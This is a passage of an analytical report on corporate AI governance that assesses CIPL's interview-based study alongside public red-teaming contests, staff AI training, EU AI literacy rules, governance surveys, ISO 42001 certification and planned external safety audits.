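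Journalists drew different lessons from the contest. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that contestants made 2,702 submissions and struggled to get chatbots to break their own rules, but easily got them to state falsehoods. CyberScoop reported wide gaps in the safety systems of models then on the market. Both accounts could be right, since the models differed greatly. According to OODA Loop, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete services with extra layers of protection.

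The published data do not identify which company's model produced which answer, so readers cannot tell whether Google's model did better than Meta's, or whether either company later fixed a fault. The contest provides good evidence about how people can mislead language models as a class, but almost none about how companies go from finding a fault to fixing it, which is central to CIPL's loop. The contest was also not fully independent of the companies. Staff from Google and Cohere, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the report on it, and the organizers sent the text to their corporate partners for review before publication. That report says the analysis was carried out independently.

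### Later public exercises

The organizers changed the format in August 2024. According to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the second contest focused on how to report flaws in a single model instead of collecting one-off tricks that worked on several. The model was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The grand prize winner for best single submission explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants looked for major flaws that the model card did not mention.

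*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a red-teaming exercise in which a panel from OLMo's safety program decided whether each of the 495 participants had demonstrated a need to change the model's documentation, and paid cash to those who had. The exercise used red teaming to improve the model card, but it covered only part of CIPL's loop, since a better model card warns users about a flaw without removing it.

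Singapore's government ran another public exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organize the 2023 contest. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models in person for cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages, and more than 300 others took part online. The models included Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* from IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator. Public exercises can add to private red teaming because engineers in one country could easily miss stereotypes that are obvious to people in another.

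### Courses, ambassadors and penalties

Staff training is meant to turn written principles into habits. Many of CIPL's participants already required general courses in ethics and compliance, and some had added courses on AI. Most of the AI training was online, though many organizations were planning workshops based on real cases.

The content of training often depends on the employee's job. The technology company in case study 28 requires everyone to take some responsible AI training as part of its business conduct course. People who work with AI get further training for their roles, with separate material on generative AI. Other organizations teach engineers about ethics and senior executives about the technology. The software company in case study 29 keeps videos, papers and recorded events in a "learning hub" open to every employee, sorted by subject, role and level.

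In case study 30, a software company's "AI ambassadors" earn badges by sharing AI news with their units, answering questions in the company chat or writing a blog post. Employees may find a colleague in their own unit easier to approach than a central governance team. But the badges reward activity, so an ambassador could earn one by posting news that nobody reads.

In case study 31, an organization's executives went further and tied bonuses, pay raises and promotions to completing mandatory training on AI ethics and compliance. CIPL calls this "soft pressure" in the title and "punitive measures" in the text. The penalties probably raised attendance and show that the executives took the training seriously, but they don't give employees a reason to apply what they learn.

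CIPL reports no completion rates or test scores, and does not compare how employees worked before and after a course. In the example of the HR team's résumé filter, better evidence might be that recruiters read more of the rejected résumés after training, or refer more doubtful cases to the ethics board. A company with a board could count the referrals from trained and untrained teams. It would still have to check whether employees had referred the right cases, because more referrals would not always mean better judgment.

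A company can have high completion rates for staff training and little change in behavior, as research on cybersecurity training shows. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual mandatory course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Extra training for those who clicked on a bad link made only a small difference. Judging an AI system is a different task from spotting a scam, so the result does not show that courses on AI ethics fail.

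### The AI literacy duty in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Companies must consider what employees already know and where they will use the system. The role-based courses in CIPL's case studies fit this requirement better than a single course for everyone. CIPL published a paper on the requirement in May 2025.

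In its published answers to questions about the AI literacy duty in Article 4, the European Commission said that companies need not measure their employees' knowledge and could keep an internal record of training. A company could therefore use a list of completed courses as evidence of compliance, even though the list would not show whether the training worked. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and having EU governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy instead.

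## Governance maturity and the limits of self-reported evidence

Governance maturity is how far an organization's AI governance has moved from stated principles to routine, measured and enforced practice. CIPL looked for participants with advanced programs, yet it describes many of those programs as early-stage. The report relies largely on self-reported evidence, meaning information that organizations provide about themselves and no outsider has checked.

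### What CIPL says about maturity

Many participants considered their programs to be at an early stage. They were focusing on writing internal policies and getting employees to adopt them, and all 20 participants were still turning general principles into practical guidelines. Many had an "AI Policy 1.0" that they expected to revise as new laws arrived.

CIPL found little agreement among companies on what an accountable AI program should contain, or on which key performance indicators would show whether it works. To measure progress, companies relied on comparisons with their peers and on internal audits, which nearly all of them conducted. They spoke of external audits as something that regulators might one day require. Most had never faced a regulator's inquiry into their AI practices.

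The appendix lists 19 practices for policies and procedures but only three for response and enforcement. This is expected of young programs, since a company writes its rules before it has violations to deal with. But the number of entries is only a rough guide, because CIPL's chapter on response also describes teams that rehearse for data breaches and plans for correcting faults found in audits, and neither has an entry in the appendix.

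These admissions of immaturity are more credible than the report's accounts of success, because CIPL wanted to show that accountable governance works and the participants had reason to present themselves well. But the admissions also partly serve the participants' interests, because their argument that overly prescriptive rules would soon be out of date is stronger if the field is young and changing fast.

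### Why "most" is not an adoption rate

CIPL usually uses words such as "some", "many" and "most" to describe how common a practice is. In a group of 20, "most" could mean 11 organizations or 19, and "many" has no clear minimum. Some statements also combine finished and unfinished work. For example, CIPL says most organizations had adopted specific processes for AI risks or were "in the process" of doing so, which puts a company with a draft in the same group as one with years of practice.

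Exact counts would help but would not show how common a practice is among companies in general. Suppose 15 of the 20 companies had an ethics board. If CIPL had drawn the 20 at random from all large companies, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 51% to 91%. But CIPL chose companies it already considered committed, so the true share is probably lower than the share in the sample, and we can't calculate how much lower from the interviews.

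### Four claims about a practice

When a company says that it carries out AI impact assessments, a reader might conclude that it does them at all, that it does them consistently, that they change its decisions, or that they reduce harm, and each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the interviews provide |
|---|---|---|
| The practice exists | A written procedure and completed assessments | Detailed descriptions from many companies |
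| The company uses it consistently | The share of its AI systems with an up-to-date assessment | Rules and reminders, but no completion rates |
| It changes decisions | Projects that the company altered, delayed or stopped as a result | One clear delay after testing, in case study 14 |
| It reduces harm | Fewer or milder harms than in similar systems without an assessment | No measurements |

The interviews are fairly good evidence that the companies' governance procedures exist. The written material CIPL also consulted, and details such as the chatbot's 11 questions, suggest that the companies were describing real procedures.

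The companies with central inventories (case study 11) could probably have documented consistent use easily by calculating what share of risk assessments their teams complete on time, but CIPL gives no such figure.

CIPL says in some case studies that a practice reduced harm or risk. It says that an organization that carefully cleans its training data "reduces the risks of unfairness, bias, and other harms" (case study 19), and that a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws has "greatly" improved a company's protections (case study 36). Both claims are plausible, but to establish the first, the organization would have to compare the model's errors for different groups before and after the cleaning. To establish the second, the company would have to show how many serious flaws it had fixed, as well as how many reports it had received.

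It is fair to ask for this kind of evidence, because CIPL's own definition of accountability requires an organization to be able to produce it.

### The case for interviews

Interviews can reveal practices that companies don't publish. One technology company keeps a "Mitigation Library", an internal database of the safeguards it has used against AI risks (case study 15). In another organization, the commercial teams built the AI governance process because customers were already demanding responsible tools, and brought in the privacy and compliance staff afterwards (case study 10). A researcher who read only public documents would probably miss both. Confidentiality also encourages candor, since few companies would want to announce that they built their governance process before involving compliance staff.

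A chosen sample also suits one of the report's stated aims, sharing examples. A company that wants to set up an ethics board learns more from companies that have one than from companies picked at random. CIPL advises readers to adapt the practices to their own size, industry and risks, and does not present them as mandatory standards.

Earlier research on privacy shows that interviews can reveal corporate practices that can't be learned from statutes. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found that the American officers had real influence and thought about what customers expected as well as what the law required, even though American privacy law looked weak and fragmented on paper. Bamberger and Mulligan, like CIPL, deliberately sought out leaders in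 the field.

### The case against relying on them

Ari Waldman reached a less favorable conclusion after interviewing engineers and other product staff, as well as lawyers, for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He found that the privacy officers' ideas often failed to reach the people who designed the products. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argued that much corporate privacy work is symbolic compliance, in which policies, assessments and training display attention to the law but do little to change products. He drew on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that American courts had come to treat an employer's anti-discrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the policies worked.

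The contrast between the two bodies of research suggests that it matters whom an interviewer asks. CIPL does not list the people it interviewed, but it quotes four by name, from Cisco, Mastercard, Google Cloud and Accenture. All four work in privacy, compliance or public policy. They know the procedures well but have a professional stake in them. A developer whose product had gone through a review could have said whether the review changed anything.

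Edelman's finding also raises a problem for CIPL's proposal that companies with certified programs might receive smaller fines. If regulators reduced fines for any company with an ethics board and a training course, the company would benefit whether or not either one worked. To avoid this, regulators would have to ask for evidence that the program changes decisions or reduces harm, which the interviews don't provide.

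Anonymity also lets companies exaggerate with little risk, because outsiders cannot contradict a company they cannot identify. Confidential interviews should also produce some accounts of failure, but the report contains few. Participants admitted that they struggled to agree on definitions, that their suppliers were at different stages of readiness, and that gaps in AI literacy made internal discussion harder. But no case study describes an assessment that missed a serious risk, a policy that employees ignored, or a harmful system that passed review.

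The 20 organizations, most of them large and with many AI systems, probably had some program failures that the report doesn't mention. The interviewers may not have asked about them, the participants may have chosen not to disclose them, or CIPL may have left them out because it was collecting good practices. Readers therefore cannot estimate how often these programs fail. They also cannot assume that the descriptions are still accurate, since Meta later moved to automate its risk reviews.

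### Scoring companies from public documents

Researchers can also study corporate governance using only what companies publish, not what they say in private. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration on AI safety, security and public trust. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, using documents available by 31 December 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases.

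The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Four of CIPL's named participants were among the 16: Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Meta (67%) and IBM (53%).

One indicator close to CIPL's subject is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who try to prevent abuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify this team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to market incentives.

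This method has the opposite weakness to CIPL's, because it misses whatever a company does but does not publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without leaving public evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Publishing details of how a company protects its models from theft could even make them easier to steal.

A public document can also give too favorable an impression. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

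Results also depend heavily on the questions asked. IBM scored lowest of the four CIPL participants assessed against the White House commitments, but far above Google and Meta in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index focuses more on how a company builds its models, while the commitments also cover topics such as watermarks and rewards for reporting flaws. A single score for "responsible AI" can therefore be misleading.

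The two kinds of evidence seem to agree in at least one case. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had kept their commitments, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely match that article's: companies had done more on technical measures such as red teaming and watermarking than on sharing information. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as compliance and require companies to publish evidence of it, for example in a report six months later.

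### What surveys add

Surveys can provide the percentages that CIPL's report lacks, although most also depend on what companies say about themselves. For *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz of Ohio State University surveyed data governance professionals at US-based companies between February and July 2023, the year of CIPL's research. Cisco, one of CIPL's participants, paid for the study, and CIPL helped distribute the questionnaire. The survey produced only 75 usable responses, even though the IAPP alone had emailed 35,000 people.

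Despite that industry support, only 10% of respondents described their company's program as well established, and 63% said that it made ethical judgments about AI case by case instead of systematically. Hirsch and colleagues warn that companies with more developed programs may have been more likely to respond, so the actual figures could be worse.

The survey also shows why opinions about a program's value are weak evidence. Everyone who rated the value of their company's responsible AI work reported at least some benefit, including people who had described the program as nonexistent or not yet implemented.

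Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers far more companies (2,972) and had support from a group of ten investors. Its sample favors large companies and gives more weight to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers. A language model searched each company's public documents and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

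The table sets both surveys beside CIPL's wording. The questions differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Practice | CIPL, 20 organizations | Hirsch and colleagues, 75 responses | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2,972 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | A "growing trend" | 56% have an internal committee | 40% report oversight by the board or a committee |
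| External advisory board | "Some" have one or plan one | 13% | No comparable figure |
| Assessing harm | "Most" have a process or are adopting one | 69% have identified the main ways their AI might harm customers | 28% report some kind of impact assessment |
| Staff training on AI | "Some" have special courses | 37% offer targeted training | 31% report a program, 12% a structured and comprehensive one |
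| Measuring the program's performance | Still working on methods | 25% | No comparable figure |

The figures are lower for practices that a company had to state explicitly. A company that did not mention a practice may still have it, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO record missing details as insufficient information. However, only 12.4% of companies reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, which CIPL's participants treat as a basic safeguard.

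*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which the IAPP produced with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, reports a much higher figure. In spring 2024, more than 670 people in 45 countries answered its survey, and 77% said that their organization was working on AI governance. "Working on" could mean anything from drafting a first policy to running a full program. When asked about the difficulties of reporting on AI governance, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics, a gap that CIPL's participants had also described.

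The same companies supply many of the examples in this literature. The IAPP and Credo AI present Mastercard and IBM as case studies, while the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO feature Vodafone, SAP and Telefónica. All five are among CIPL's named participants. Several such reports may therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

### Certification and outside auditors

An outside check could test companies' claims about themselves without requiring them to publish everything. CIPL's participants were very interested in certification, and many hoped that a certificate would one day serve as a "seal" of ethical and accountable conduct. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is narrower and sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to control its AI.

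To certify a company, an outside auditor checks whether it has set objectives, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The auditor also samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the company has these practices, and some evidence that it uses them consistently.

Certification does not establish that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and, within the standard's requirements, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The HR team from case study 9 could work for a certified company and still use a résumé filter that rejects too many older applicants. An auditor might confirm that the team had completed its assessment but not test the filter.

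Google and Meta will soon face another kind of outside check. In September 2026 they signed an accord with the White House, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation that emphasizes internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

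The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work before those standards are ready. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the audits have no completion deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and a working auditor wrote the other article, so both could gain from stricter rules. But their concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

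These audits will concern the safety of AI models, which is only part of CIPL's framework. They may not examine how an HR department rates the risks of its software. The dated commitments also do not require the companies to publish the results, so the public may learn that Google and Meta have hired auditors but not what the auditors found.
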